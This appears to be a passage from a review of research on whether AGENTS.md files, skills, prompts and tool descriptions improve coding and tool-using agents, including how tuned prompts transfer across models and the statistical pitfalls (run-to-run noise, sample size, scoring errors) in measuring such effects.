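In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) tested newer models, using Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.5. Each agent worked under three conditions: no guidance, the full AGENTS.md in the prompt throughout, and only a hint in the prompt to consult a small wiki, which the agent could open when needed. Claude Code attempted 15 tasks and Codex 17, all from three Python projects, with three attempts per task in each condition.

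| Guidance | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 58.8% |
| Full AGENTS.md | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Wiki to open when needed | 55.6% | 52.9% |

None of the differences was significant. The wiki condition also changed the content, because the wikis for two of the projects were about 10 and 18 times as long as the AGENTS.md files, but the extra material did not help either.

A study this small could easily miss a useful effect. In Khatri's simulations, a study with 17 tasks and three attempts at each detected a true difference of 30 points only 57% of the time. Detecting a 10-point difference reliably would take 120 to 200 tasks. In the paper's figures, increasing the attempts per task from three to ten raised the chance of detecting a 15-point effect from 13% to 58%, which contradicts Khatri's claim that more attempts barely help.

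The paper also puts the differences at under 10 points for Claude Code and under 15 for Codex, but acknowledges that the study was too small to establish these limits firmly. On most tasks, agents either always succeeded or always failed, whatever the guidance, which makes the results look stable but leaves little chance of detecting an effect.

Khatri then examined failures in which the code missed only a few tests. One task needed code that refreshes a login token before it expires, but the agent wrote code that retried after a failure. Khatri attributes such errors to a lack of programming skill rather than missing facts about the project. Reruns of two of these tasks supported this explanation, since the AGENTS.md file did not get either agent to pass a task it had failed. A task-specific instruction such as "refresh the token before it expires" might well have done so, but the study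 did not test such instructions.

### When guidance saves work

One warning did change how an agent worked. The AGENTS.md file for opshin, one of the three projects, notes that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the whole suite an average of 3.67 times per attempt without guidance, 2.44 times with the full file and 1.67 times with the wiki. Its average time per attempt fell by about 24% with either form of guidance. This finding is tentative because Khatri noticed the pattern only after the experiment and it rests on five tasks at most. The warning would plausibly help, though, because an agent could otherwise learn how slow the suite was only by running it.

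In *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026), agents given an AGENTS.md file produced an average of 20% fewer output tokens and finished in 130 seconds instead of 163. Median input tokens hardly changed, and the drop in output came mainly from a few runs that used very many tokens. As *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation* (2026) points out, the experiment tested the file as a whole, so it cannot show which instructions produced the savings.

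These savings seem to contradict the higher costs in the ETH Zurich evaluation. Khatri suggests that the tasks in one study may have been harder for its agents than the tasks in the other were for theirs, and describes the ETH Zurich study as a test of Claude-family agents. But that study also tested two OpenAI models in Codex, and their costs rose too. The results may also differ because the files contained different instructions, since a warning about a slow test suite reduces an agent's work and an instruction to test thoroughly adds to it. Neither study compared these two kinds of instruction directly.

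### Asking an agent to do more

*Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (Weinberger and Hozez, 2026) measured the cost of individual instructions in the user's request. Each of its 24 small coding tasks had a plain prompt that stated the goal, the files the agent could change, the criteria for success, the test command and when to stop. The researchers left this text intact and added a sentence or two. They first tried many additions on 16 tasks, then retested six large open models on the eight held-out tasks, using the additions that had been most expensive for each model. They also retested all six models with an instruction to work efficiently.

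| Added instruction | Models retested | Reasoning tokens relative to the plain prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Develop several approaches, compare them and implement the best | 6 | 2.4 to 7.4 times |
| Clean up nearby code | 2 | 3.1 to 4.3 times |
| Think very deeply | 5 | 1.6 to 2.2 times |
| Be certain beyond any doubt | 2 | 1.5 to 1.9 times |
| Make the smallest sufficient change and stop when the tests pass | 6 | 0.5 to 1.2 times |

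A longer prompt alone did not increase reasoning. As a control, Weinberger and Hozez added a paragraph that only restated the scope, criteria and test command, and reasoning stayed at about 1.0 times its level with the plain prompt. The increases with other instructions therefore came from what those instructions asked the agent to do.

The researchers also tested four wordings of the request for several approaches. All four increased reasoning in each of the three models, from about 3.0 times with a concise version to 6.7 times with a wordy one. Wording affected how much work the agent did, but making the request at all mattered more.

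The extra reasoning did not make the agents more successful. They completed 96.5% of attempts with the plain prompt and 95.2% when asked for several approaches. They typically worked out about three additional solutions in their reasoning, discarded them and implemented one.

The researchers found little evidence that asking for several approaches helped more on hard tasks. When they identified hard combinations of task and model from one set of runs and measured the effect in another, the plain prompt already succeeded 98.3% of the time and the gain was 0.4 points. They had initially found a gain of 4.8 points, from 80.5% to 85.3%, in 17 combinations where the plain prompt succeeded less than 90% of the time. But they had used the same results to choose those combinations and measure the gain. A combination can look hard because a few attempts happened to fail, and its next attempts will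 then tend to do better with any prompt.

These tasks were too easy to show whether comparing approaches helps with difficult design decisions. Each involved fewer than four files, and almost none depended on a choice of architecture. With success already so high, the experiment could detect only changes of about 2.8 points or more.

Missing and false information caused more trouble than repetition. Success fell to 83%, the lowest rate in the benchmark, on tasks whose prompts didn't name the fault. In one such task, the agent was told only that something was wrong with "price and discount calculations" and asked to improve it. A false hint about the problem's location raised the amount of reasoning to 2.6 times the usual level, but a paragraph of irrelevant background barely changed it.

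In a later test with an ambiguous task, Claude Sonnet 5 failed three of five attempts when instructed to work efficiently and none without that instruction. In the failed attempts, it stopped when the visible tests passed and never opened the file that contained the remaining requirements.

### Written procedures for specialised work

Some guidance, such as the agent skills that Fan and colleagues studied, covers a type of task instead of a whole project. Two trials of skills had very different results.

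*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and agent software on 87 tasks from eight fields. Skills written or chosen by people raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 98 public skills for software engineering on 980 tasks with four such combinations. With the skills, the average share of checks passed rose only from 76.6% to 76.9%.

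Much of this disagreement probably comes from differences in how much the agents already knew. In one SkillsBench task, agents use river flow records to identify places at risk of flooding. Without the skill, they improvised a statistical method and succeeded in 1.9% of attempts. With the skill, which named the standard method for such records and the functions that implement it, they succeeded in 68.5%. Gains were smaller in software engineering, which models know better, at 11.6 percentage points.

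The choice of tasks also favoured a large gain, because Li and colleagues accepted only tasks that were much easier with a skill. Their average therefore does not predict the benefit of adding a skill to ordinary work. Some of the skills included working scripts, which save an agent from writing the code itself. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) notes that SkillsBench has changed between versions, so gains reported in other papers may refer to different tasks.

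In Han and colleagues' trial, a model wrote ten tasks based on each skill. The prompts listed the files to change and the criteria for success, so they may already have contained much of what the agent needed. Four skills helped significantly and two did harm, but with 98 tests at the usual 5% threshold, chance alone could produce about five significant results.

The largest gain, 17.7 points, came from the skill for Viper, a library for handling configuration settings. The gain has a clear explanation, because the tasks expected the agent to use Viper, and it did so in all 40 runs with the skill, compared with 20 of 40 without it.

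A relevant skill can also mislead an agent. One task required the agent to put four files in a folder named "ci", but the skill's template for this kind of file used a different location. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the template, and its score fell from 16 of 16 checks to 2.

SkillsBench provides only weak evidence that short skills work better than long ones, although it has been cited for that finding. Scores rose by 0.7 points on tasks with the longest skills and by 14.5 to 21.5 points on tasks with shorter ones. But only five tasks had skills in the longest group, and Li and colleagues did not test long and short versions of the same skill.

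The researchers also had three models write their own skills, then tested each model in a new session with the skills it had written. Success fell 8 to 12 points below the rate with no skills. In 10 of the 12 Codex and Gemini runs the researchers inspected, the agent never opened the skill, so the drop may not mean that models cannot supply the knowledge they lack.

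## Tests of transfer to other models and tasks

Developers often improve a prompt or tool description with one model and then use it with another, as when they switch providers or publish tools for agents they know nothing about. To test whether the improvement carries over, researchers tune a prompt on one model, give it unchanged to other models, and compare each model's score with its own score under the original prompt.

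Transfer can mean using the same prompt or tool documentation with a different model, with the same model on a different task, or in an agent with a different design, such as one that divides the work among several models. A different model may come from another company or be a newer or larger version of the original. Most of the experiments below change the model. Lu and colleagues come closest to testing a new agent design by comparing a single agent with a group of agents, but chance could explain the reversals they found.

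When a team tests many versions of a prompt on one model and keeps the best, its score on that model tends to overstate the prompt's benefit. The gain would then appear to shrink on a second model even if the prompt worked equally well there.

### Chess puzzles on eight models

In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) tuned prompts for eight models on Lichess chess puzzles. The starting instruction was "Solve the chess puzzle by finding the single best move", and the models also received the position and a list of legal moves. Six automatic methods rewrote the instruction, added solved examples or did both. The researchers used 559 puzzles for tuning and another 559 for testing. Four of the eight models improved significantly with at least one method. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite gained the most, rising from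 26.3% to 33.9%.

The researchers then tested the best prompt for each of seven models on the other models. They left out GPT-5.6 Luna as a source because its best prompt was the original one. Accuracy rose in 31 of the 49 combinations, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two. The prompt tuned for Jev 1.13 raised accuracy on all seven other models, by 0.2 to 3.1 points. The prompt tuned for Flash Lite, which had produced the largest gain on its own model, lowered accuracy on five of the other seven.

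Jev's prompt improved all the other models, but this is less remarkable than it sounds. The smallest gain was one puzzle, and if each prompt were equally likely to raise or lower each model's accuracy, there would be about a 5% chance that at least one of the seven prompts improved all the other models. The gain for DeepSeek V4 Pro is more convincing. Jev's prompt raised its accuracy from 14.5% to 17.6%, while the best method for tuning on DeepSeek itself averaged only 16.3%.

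Jev picks from the legal moves rather than writing text, so tuning the prompt on it could not favour advice about how to phrase or format a reply. That may have left more general chess advice in the prompt, although Lesort and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The prompts that worked best for Flash Lite consisted mostly of solved examples, which can affect models differently. One method that only adds examples raised Flash Lite's accuracy by 6.1 points and lowered Luna's by 8.5, even though it built a separate set of examples for each model. Luna normally writes about 1,500 tokens per move and Flash Lite about 14. Examples with short answers may have shortened Luna's reasoning, but the study does not report whether Luna's replies became shorter.

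### Small losses and partial gains

Transfer was less successful in *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Meta. They tuned a system prompt for each of eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families, then tried every prompt on every model. The task, from the ANLI benchmark, was to decide whether a passage supports a statement, contradicts it or does neither. When a model received a prompt tuned for another model, its accuracy was on average 1.4 points lower than with its original prompt.

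That is about six of the 400 questions. The models gave the same answer as before on 90.4% of questions, so most of the borrowed prompts changed little. Chlenski and colleagues also report asymmetric transfer, in which one model's prompt could help a second model but the second's did not help the first. Some asymmetry is inevitable with 400 questions, because a change of two or three points for any one pair could be chance.

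A further analysis gives stronger evidence that prompts affect models differently. The researchers measured how each new prompt shifted a model's confidence in its answer to every question. On average, the shifts in one model explained only 9% of the variation in another model's shifts. For the prompts that worked best across models, the figure was 4%. Two models can therefore gain equally from a prompt while improving on different questions.

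Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *No Loss, No Gain*, found larger gains. Their method, GRACE, revises a prompt using both failed and successful examples, and shortens it when progress stalls. They tuned prompts on DeepSeek-V3 for five difficult reasoning tasks, which raised its average accuracy from 77.5% to 94.1%. The same prompts raised average accuracy from 77.9% to 85.2% on Llama-3.3-70B and from 74.3% to 80.2% on GPT-4.1.

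They also tuned prompts on GPT-4.1 itself, which shows how much better that model could have done.

| Task | GPT-4.1, starting prompt | GPT-4.1, prompt tuned on DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4.1, prompt tuned on GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric shapes | 43.0% | 52.0% | 94.5% |
| Translation errors | 72.9% | 80.7% | 85.0% |
| Sarcasm | 93.7% | 93.7% | 95.8% |
| Film recommendations | 75.0% | 92.1% | 97.1% |
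| Reasoning about beliefs | 87.0% | 82.5% | 96.5% |
| Average | 74.3% | 80.2% | 93.8% |

The borrowed prompts gave GPT-4.1 about 30% of the average gain it got from its own, but the share varied greatly by task. The film prompt kept most of its benefit, while the prompt for reasoning about beliefs lowered GPT-4.1's score by 18 correct answers out of 400. The real gap is probably somewhat smaller than the one in the table, because Shi and colleagues tested several of the best tuned prompts and reported the highest result.

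Some models may be better at using prompts written for other models. In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026) deleted as much as they could from a prompt's worked examples without changing a model's output, removing an average of 65% of the characters. Prompts shortened for some models worked well on others, and some models could use the prompts shortened for most other models. However, each deletion had to preserve the output on only two test requests, so the shortened prompts may suit those requests unusually well.

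### A prompt that stopped a small model from correcting errors

The most severe failure comes from a study of grammar correction, in which a model must fix errors without rewriting correct sentences. Karpo and Chernodub (2026), in *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections*, started from a prompt with a list of 25 error types and eight examples, then used Claude Opus 4.6 to tune a version for each of four models. The table shows F0.5, a score out of 100 that combines precision (the share of the model's edits that were right) and recall (the share of errors it fixed), with more weight on precision.

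| Prompt | Qwen3-8B | GPT-4.1-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | 50.7 | 55.8 | 57.6 | 55.2 |
| Tuned on Qwen3-8B | 52.3 | 54.9 | 58.5 | 56.7 |
| Tuned on GPT-4.1-mini | 42.2 | 57.4 | 58.0 | 58.2 |
| Tuned on Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.5 | 57.0 | 59.5 | 58.2 |
| Tuned on Gemini 3 Flash | 23.6 | 54.1 | 58.4 | 59.0 |

Every model did best with its own prompt, but the three commercial models usually also gained from one another's. Qwen3-8B, the small open model, did worse with each of their prompts. Its score fell by more than half with Gemini's prompt. Its precision hardly changed, but the share of errors it fixed dropped from 30.2% to 6.8%.

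The likely reason is that the two models had opposite faults. With the starting prompt, Gemini made many unnecessary edits. Its tuned prompt limited these edits with a short list of permitted punctuation changes and an example that needed no correction. Qwen was already cautious, so with the same limits it corrected almost nothing.

Qwen received five sentences at a time with the starting prompt and 15 with the borrowed ones, and larger batches made it edit less. But batch size cannot explain most of the collapse, because Qwen scored about 20 points higher with the GPT and Claude prompts than with Gemini's at the same batch size. Karpo and Chernodub ran each combination only once, which matters more for the differences of a point or less among the commercial models than for Qwen's collapse.

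They also gave each commercial model's prompt to a larger model from the same company. On the BEA-2019 test set, the prompt tuned on Gemini 3 Flash raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 72.9 to 78.3. On a second test set, CoNLL-2014, GPT-5.4 gained 1.5 points with the prompt tuned on GPT-4.1-mini, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost 0.2 with the prompt tuned on Sonnet. Tuning a prompt on a cheaper model and deploying it on a larger one from the same company can therefore work, but the prompt needs to be tested on the larger model.

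### The Prompting Inversion

In *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, Khan (2025) argues that a prompt can change from helpful to harmful as models improve, and calls this the Prompting Inversion. The study compared three prompts on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. The first contained only the problem, the second added a request to think step by step, and the third began "You are a pure mathematical reasoning engine" and set four rules. The model had to use only the numbers and relationships in the problem, avoid outside common sense, show all its arithmetic, and put "Final Answer:" before its answer. Khan wrote these rules to prevent mistakes seen in weaker models.

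| Model | Problems | Problem only | Step by step | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 86.0% | 91.0% | 93.0% |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 88.0% | 93.0% | 97.0% |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 97.0% | 99.0% | 97.0% |
| GPT-5 | 1,317 | 94.0% | 96.4% | 94.0% |

The advantage of the rules on GPT-4o could easily be due to chance. With the rules, the model solved four problems that it had got wrong with the step-by-step request. Even if the rules caused no new errors, four differences between equally good prompts would all favor the same prompt one time in eight.

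The result for GPT-5 is more certain. On the full set, the step-by-step request beat the rules by 31 problems, or 2.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.7 to 4.0. But the inversion is a claim about the change between the two models, from 4 points in favour of the rules to 2.4 points against. That 6.4-point change has a margin of error of about 6.2, so it barely passes the usual threshold for significance.

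The grading may also have favoured the rules. The program looked first for the words "Final Answer:", which only the rules required, then for a boxed answer, and otherwise took the last number in the reply. A correct reply that ended "160 minutes (2 hours and 40 minutes)" would be read as 40 and marked wrong. This could account for part of the rules' advantage on GPT-4o. It also makes the GPT-5 result more convincing, because the rules scored lower on that model despite the easier grading.

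GPT-5 solved 1,238 problems with the rules and the same number with no instruction, so the rules were harmful only in comparison with a request for step-by-step work alone. The rules included that request, but the rest of them cancelled its benefit.

Khan's explanation for the pattern is that the rules prevent errors in a middling model but restrict a strong one. In one problem, Ben's iPhone is "two times older" than a one-year-old phone. GPT-5 normally took this to mean two years old. Under the rules, it added two years to one and got three.

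The explanation is plausible but rests on three errors in the sample of 100 problems. The paper's account of its data is also not always reliable. It presents one correct GPT-4o answer as an error, and the identifier it gives for GPT-5 is dated October 2024, ten months before OpenAI released that model.

Other results don't support a general rule that stronger models need less structure. In the grammar study, adding the list of 25 error types to a prompt with examples helped Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, two of the three strongest models, but lowered the scores of the other four commercial models. In the 8-puzzle experiment, the longest prompt helped GPT-5-Thinking but not GPT-5-mini. The content of an instruction probably matters more than its length. A ban on common sense stops a strong model from using something it does well, while a list of error types defines the task in a way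 the model could not have guessed.

A prompt can also fail on a new model version because of what it leaves out. Suppose a customer-service prompt never says to reply in the customer's language, because the current model does so anyway. The developer has no reason to notice the gap until a newer model starts replying in English. A fuller prompt would prevent this, but it would also have more rules that may stop being useful. Khan's experiment cannot show which risk is greater, because every problem in it states everything the model needs.

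### An older rewriting method with newer agents

EasyTool condenses tool documentation into a short instruction. When Guo and colleagues tested it on StableToolBench with GPT-4.1 as the main agent, the agent did worse than with the original descriptions. They attribute this to EasyTool's instructions for the rewriting model, which its developers refined by hand for ChatGPT and Vicuna-30B, and say that the Play2Prompt study found the same.

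They did not test this explanation. A simpler one is that EasyTool may remove useful details when it shortens documentation. An older model that struggled with long documentation could gain more from the shorter text than it lost in missing details, but a newer model that handles long text well would only lose the details. In that case, the condensed descriptions would be worse for GPT-4.1 no matter how well EasyTool's instructions suited the model that wrote the descriptions.

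Two experiments could separate these explanations. One would give the same condensed descriptions to an old and a new agent, to test whether the results depend on the agent using them. The other would have an old and a new model write descriptions for the same agent, to test the effect of the model that wrote them.

Tool descriptions can transfer between agents. Those from Trace-Free+, Guo's own system, also brought small gains for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. But even if a method helped agents in 2024, a developer needs to compare its output with the original text again before applying it to a current agent.

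### From the tuning task to a related one

A prompt may also fail to carry over to a different task, even when the model stays the same. Lesort's team tested whether prompts tuned on chess puzzles improved play against Stockfish, a very strong chess program. Three models each played from ten starting positions, three times per position, for up to ten moves. They measured how much worse each move was than Stockfish's choice. The average gap shrank slightly for all three models, but none of the changes was significant.

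This measure was unlikely to detect a modest improvement, because a few blunders determine the result. Judging by the reported averages, a single move that allows checkmate counts as a loss of roughly 100,000 points on a scale where a pawn is worth 100. Checkmates fell from 9 to 6 in DeepSeek V4 Pro's 30 games and from 14 to 9 in Qwen3.8 27B's 30 games. The combined fall, from 23 to 15 in 60 games, could be due to chance, so the experiment does not show whether better puzzle-solving carried over to play.

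The grammar study tested the four models' tuned prompts on CoNLL-2014, whose sentences were not used in the tuning. Compared with the starting prompt, Gemini 3 Flash gained 4.0 points and Qwen3-8B gained 4.8, while GPT-4.1-mini lost 0.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 0.4. The two losses are small enough to be noise in single runs, but neither model kept the gain it had shown on the tuning data (1.6 and 1.9 points).

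### Why prompts fail to transfer

Researchers have suggested that these failures may occur because a prompt overfits the tasks used to tune it, suits the particular features of one model, repeats information that a stronger model already has, or conflicts with behavior that a model learned in training.

Overfitting is the easiest to test because researchers can keep the model and change the data. In *APO-DD*, Takada, Okatsu and colleagues (2026) changed the data and the model separately. The task was to sort messages from a busy group chat into separate conversations. They tuned the instructions and the message layout, separately and together, using Qwen3.5-9B and chats about the Ubuntu operating system. The best new layout added a list of participants and marked later messages as background that the model could not select. They compared four ways of assigning messages to conversations, and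 a new layout improved Qwen's score with each.

With Qwen, the best layout also worked on Slack conversations, which it had not been tuned for, raising the score from 47.3 to 66.9 out of 100. But when Takada and colleagues tested the new layouts on Gemma-4-12B, again using the Ubuntu chats, layouts from most of the four methods scored below the starting prompt. The layouts were therefore more specific to Qwen than to a particular set of chats. Reworded instructions carried over better, beating the starting prompt on Gemma in all three cases where tuning had changed them. The team ran the tuning only once per setting, and some of the layouts contained brief instructions, so the effects of layout and wording are not perfectly separated.

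The chess and ANLI experiments also suggest that a prompt's effect depends on the model. Both tested every model on the same questions, so if a prompt helps one model and hurts another, a change of task cannot explain the difference. The experiments do not show which quirk of the models is responsible.

None of the studies directly tests whether stronger models gain less because they already have the information in the prompt. GPT-4.1's results are evidence against that explanation in one case. It started below DeepSeek-V3 on the five reasoning tasks and gained 19.5 points from its own prompts, so it had much room to improve when prompts taken from another model raised its score by only 5.9 points.

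Conflict with trained habits could explain the results for both Khan's rules and Gemini's grammar prompt, since each corrected a fault that the next model did not have. Testing this explanation would require removing one rule at a time and rerunning both the old and the new model. Neither study did this, so it is unclear whether a single sentence, such as the ban on common sense, caused most of the harm.

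## Why the effect of clarity is hard to isolate

Even a test that removes a single sentence from a prompt can show a false gain from clarity or hide a real one. The score might have changed on a second run with the same prompt, the scoring program might be wrong, or the agent might succeed or fail at the tasks with or without that sentence. A real effect may come from facts, length or examples that changed along with the wording, rather than from clarity.

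### How much results vary when nothing changes

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested twelve combinations of model, agent software and settings on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software issues. They ran each combination ten times without changing anything. Within each combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Half of the combinations used temperature 0, at which a model should always pick its most probable next token. Results for these combinations varied about as much as for the others, because small numerical differences in the computation can still change which token the model picks.

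In two runs on the same issue, Qwen3-32B began its reasoning with the same 93 tokens, then wrote "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. After "Let me search", it looked in a single file and put its fix in the wrong place. After "Let me check", it searched the whole directory and solved the issue. A reworded instruction can also change an early token, so a different result on one task is almost no evidence that the new wording was clearer.

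On SPRING-5, the benchmark of 20 tools with planted documentation defects, Huang measured the noise floor, which is the variation between runs with identical text. In 95% of comparisons for a single tool, the cost index in one evaluation was between 0.64 and 1.56 times the index in another. A common rule counts a new description as better if the index falls by at least 10%. With Luna, the weaker of the two models, 11.9% of comparisons met this rule even though the descriptions were identical.

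Another 19.0% counted as harm, because the threshold for harm was a rise of only 5%. Under these rules, a rewriting method that did nothing would appear to damage more tools than it improved. The combined index for all 20 tools was much steadier, so the problem mainly affects claims about how many individual tools a method helped.

Huang first estimated the noise using tools whose descriptions a rewriting method had left unchanged, since any difference between their new and original results must be noise. This requires no extra runs, but the unchanged tools are not a random sample. A method usually rewrites a description because something in the agent's runs drew attention to the tool, and tools with erratic results draw more attention.

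With Sol, the stronger model, only 11 of the 20 tools were ever left unedited, and their results varied about a fifth as much between runs as those of the other nine. The shortcut showed no false wins, while direct measurement showed false wins in 9.2% of comparisons. Huang had concluded from the shortcut that Sol was much less noisy than Luna, but direct measurement gave similar estimates for the two models. Direct measurement only requires running the original description several times and comparing the runs.

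### How many tasks a study needs

Suppose an agent completes 50% of tasks with the old description and would complete 56% with a new one. A researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting this improvement (80% power), and no more than a 5% chance of reporting a difference if there is none. If each version gets its own independent set of tasks and one attempt at each, the number of tasks needed per version is approximately

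n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. With p₁ = 0.50 and p₂ = 0.56, n is 7.84 × 0.4964 / 0.0036, or about 1,080 tasks per version. Few experiments on tool documentation use close to that many. With 50 tasks per version, the size of τ-bench's airline domain, the rate would have to rise from 50% to about 76% for the same test to detect the change reliably.

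Pairing can considerably reduce the number of attempts needed. In a paired test, the agent attempts the same tasks with both versions, and only the tasks whose outcome changes count as evidence. Suppose 12% of tasks change from failure to success and 6% from success to failure. The improvement is still six percentage points, but about 390 tasks are enough, which means 780 attempts instead of 2,160.

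The number of tasks that pairing saves depends on how often outcomes change by chance. *WatchPoint* (2026) reports that 11.5% of 980 web-development tasks switched between pass and fail across two identical runs at temperature 0. An agent that varies this much could plausibly produce the 18% in this example. If success on a task with one version were independent of success with the other, about half of the outcomes would differ and the paired test would again need about 1,080 tasks.

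Researchers can also repeat each task. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with the typical variation they observed, detecting a two-point gain on the benchmark's 500 tasks takes about nine full runs per version, and detecting a one-point gain takes about 36. Repetition averages out the randomness in an agent's behaviour, but it cannot show whether the new text would also help on other tasks.

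In studies of tool documentation, the number of tools matters as much as the number of tasks, because all tasks for a tool share one description. Huang simulated comparisons between two rewriting methods, measuring each method's cost as a ratio to the original cost. With 20 tools, a true difference of 0.20 would be detected 54% of the time, and a difference of 0.10 only 19% of the time. Reaching 80% power would take about 39 tools for the larger difference and 162 for the smaller one. SPRING-5 therefore cannot rank the three weakest methods in its own comparison.

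### When the scoring is wrong

A larger sample doesn't help if the benchmark marks wrong answers as correct. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) had three experts review records of agents' work on four tool-calling benchmarks and judge whether the agent had done what the user asked. The team compared the experts' verdicts with the benchmarks' official ones.

| Benchmark | How it scores | Tasks reviewed | Disagreements | Rate |
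|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, version 4 | Compares calls and the final state with an answer key | 200 | 40 | 20.0% |
| τ²-bench, retail | Checks the database and the agent's messages | 112 | 11 | 9.8% |
| LiveMCPBench | Model judge | 95 | 29 | 30.5% |
| MCP-Atlas | Model judge | 89 | 12 | 13.5% |
| Total | | 496 | 92 | 18.5% |

The 18.5% error rate covers only these 496 tasks, with one model's attempts on each benchmark. Vaghasiya and colleagues do not describe how they picked the tasks, so the rate may differ for the full benchmarks. The paper also introduces a competing benchmark, which gives the team some interest in finding faults with existing ones. Still, the errors they describe are easy to recognise. In one τ²-bench task, a user cancelled two flights and asked what the remaining ones cost. The agent correctly answered $708, but the scoring program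 required "1628", a total that included cancelled flights. (The paper lists this under retail, but it is clearly an airline task.) In another, a user wanted to return two orders, and the agent only transferred the conversation to a human. The attempt was marked as a pass because the database was supposed to stay unchanged.

Scoring errors that are unrelated to the description shrink the measured gain. The measured gain equals the true gain multiplied by 1 − a − b, where a is the share of successes marked as failures and b is the share of failures marked as successes. If both were 18.5%, a true gain of 10 points would be measured as 6.3, and detecting it would take about two and a half times as many tasks as with error-free scoring.

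Scoring errors that depend on the text are worse, because they can create a gain or reverse one. A new description might lead the agent to phrase its answers in the form that the scoring program accepts, as some of the answer templates that Hua and colleagues tested did. Huang's program for the Berkeley benchmark at first marked 15 calls wrong because the agent had entered a year as the number 2019, as the schema required, while the answer key had it as text. A clearer explanation of the schema could therefore have lowered the score. Fixing the fault raised the baseline from 55.1% to 59.1%, a larger change than either gain that Huang was trying to measure.

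A model judge can also add noise to benchmark scores. Vaghasiya and colleagues ran the same set-up 23 times on the 95 tasks in LiveMCPBench, and scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with an average of 69.4%. In each run, the agent behaved differently and a model wrote new scoring criteria for every task before judging it. The experiment cannot separate the effects of these two sources of variation.

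The 18.9-point range overstates the usual difference between two runs because it compares the two most extreme of 23. The standard deviation was 5.4 points, so two single runs would differ by more than about 7.6 points roughly a third of the time. Most of the gains reported for rewritten descriptions are smaller than that. The standard deviation is also slightly higher than the 4.7 points expected if every task independently had a 69% chance of success. Real tasks vary in difficulty, which should make the expected figure even lower. Something may therefore have affected many tasks at once in some runs, though 23 runs are too few to be sure.

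### Tasks that no description can improve

Better text cannot raise an agent's accuracy on tasks it already completes with the original text. Huang's re-analysis of the Berkeley benchmark shows how such tasks can hide an effect. It covers 20 real functions whose documentation nobody had deliberately damaged, with 323 queries held out for testing. Two versions of Huang's online loop, which revises descriptions as it processes records of single runs, raised Luna's accuracy from 59.1% by 3.4 and 1.9 points, but neither gain was clearly different from zero.

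Huang then divided the queries by whether Sol had answered them correctly with the original documentation, leaving out two functions for which the schema or answer key made some queries impossible to answer. Sol answered 62% correctly, and on these Luna already scored 94.5%. On the other 98 queries, Luna scored 2.0% with the original text and 7.1% and 8.2% with the rewritten versions. The rewrites did help on these harder queries, but they only raised the number of correct answers from two to seven or eight. If 62% of tasks cannot improve, a 10-point gain on the rest raises the overall score by only 3.8 points.

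Huang used Sol's results to pick the hard queries, so Luna's unlucky failures did not determine which queries counted as hard. This avoids the selection problem in Weinberger and Hozez's first analysis of hard tasks.

Clearer text does not necessarily fix hard tasks either. Huang read all 121 queries that both models failed with the original text and judged that rewriting the description could help with 72. In 50 of these, the description called for a value that the schema did not allow. For example, one music-search function accepted only a whole number for the year, but its description gave "dontcare" as the value for songs from any year. The models invented a year or entered 0. Leaving the field empty would have been correct, but the description did not mention that option.

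No rewrite of the description could fix the other 49. Ten requests gave a date without a year, but the answer key expected 2023. In another ten, the answer key used "Vancouver" for one query and "Sydney, AU" for another, so no single rule about city names could satisfy both. Seven needed a parameter that was missing from the schema. A benchmark with many such queries will make every rewriting method look weak.

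Saturation can also leave a large study with little useful evidence. *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (Wei-Jung Huang, 2026; SPRING-5 is by a different researcher) tested whether instructions written by a model help with data-science work. The main experiment ran nine model configurations on 56 tasks under five conditions, with three attempts each, for a total of 7,560 runs. Without instructions, the models succeeded more than 80% of the time on 28 tasks and less than 30% of the time on another 11, so only 17 tasks left much room for change in either direction. On those 17, the full instructions lowered success by 2.6 points, but the 95% interval ran from −11.1 to +5.2, so they could have helped or hurt substantially.

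### What else changes along with the wording

If a gain survives these checks, researchers still have to find out which change caused it. Most of the rewrites they have tested add facts, and many also change the length, include examples or alter the tool's interface. Simply adding a sentence can also have an effect. Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, tested whether a coding agent does better when it is told its token limit. The agent, based on an open model with 30 billion weights, had to repair small Python programs and was cut off when it reached the limit. It attempted each of the 136 tasks four times.

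| Sentence added to the system prompt | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 53.5% |
| The task's token limit | 57.9% |
| A statement that the task belongs to a batch of automated evaluations | 60.7% |

Stating the limit raised the success rate by 4.4 points compared with adding no sentence. Without a placebo, this would have looked like a benefit of telling the agent its budget. But the placebo, a sentence about the batch, raised the rate by 7.2 points, so the budget information had no benefit beyond that of an unrelated sentence. Nabi and colleagues tested only one placebo in this comparison, and its mention of evaluation may itself have affected the model. Even so, the result shows that a prompt with nothing added can be a misleading baseline.

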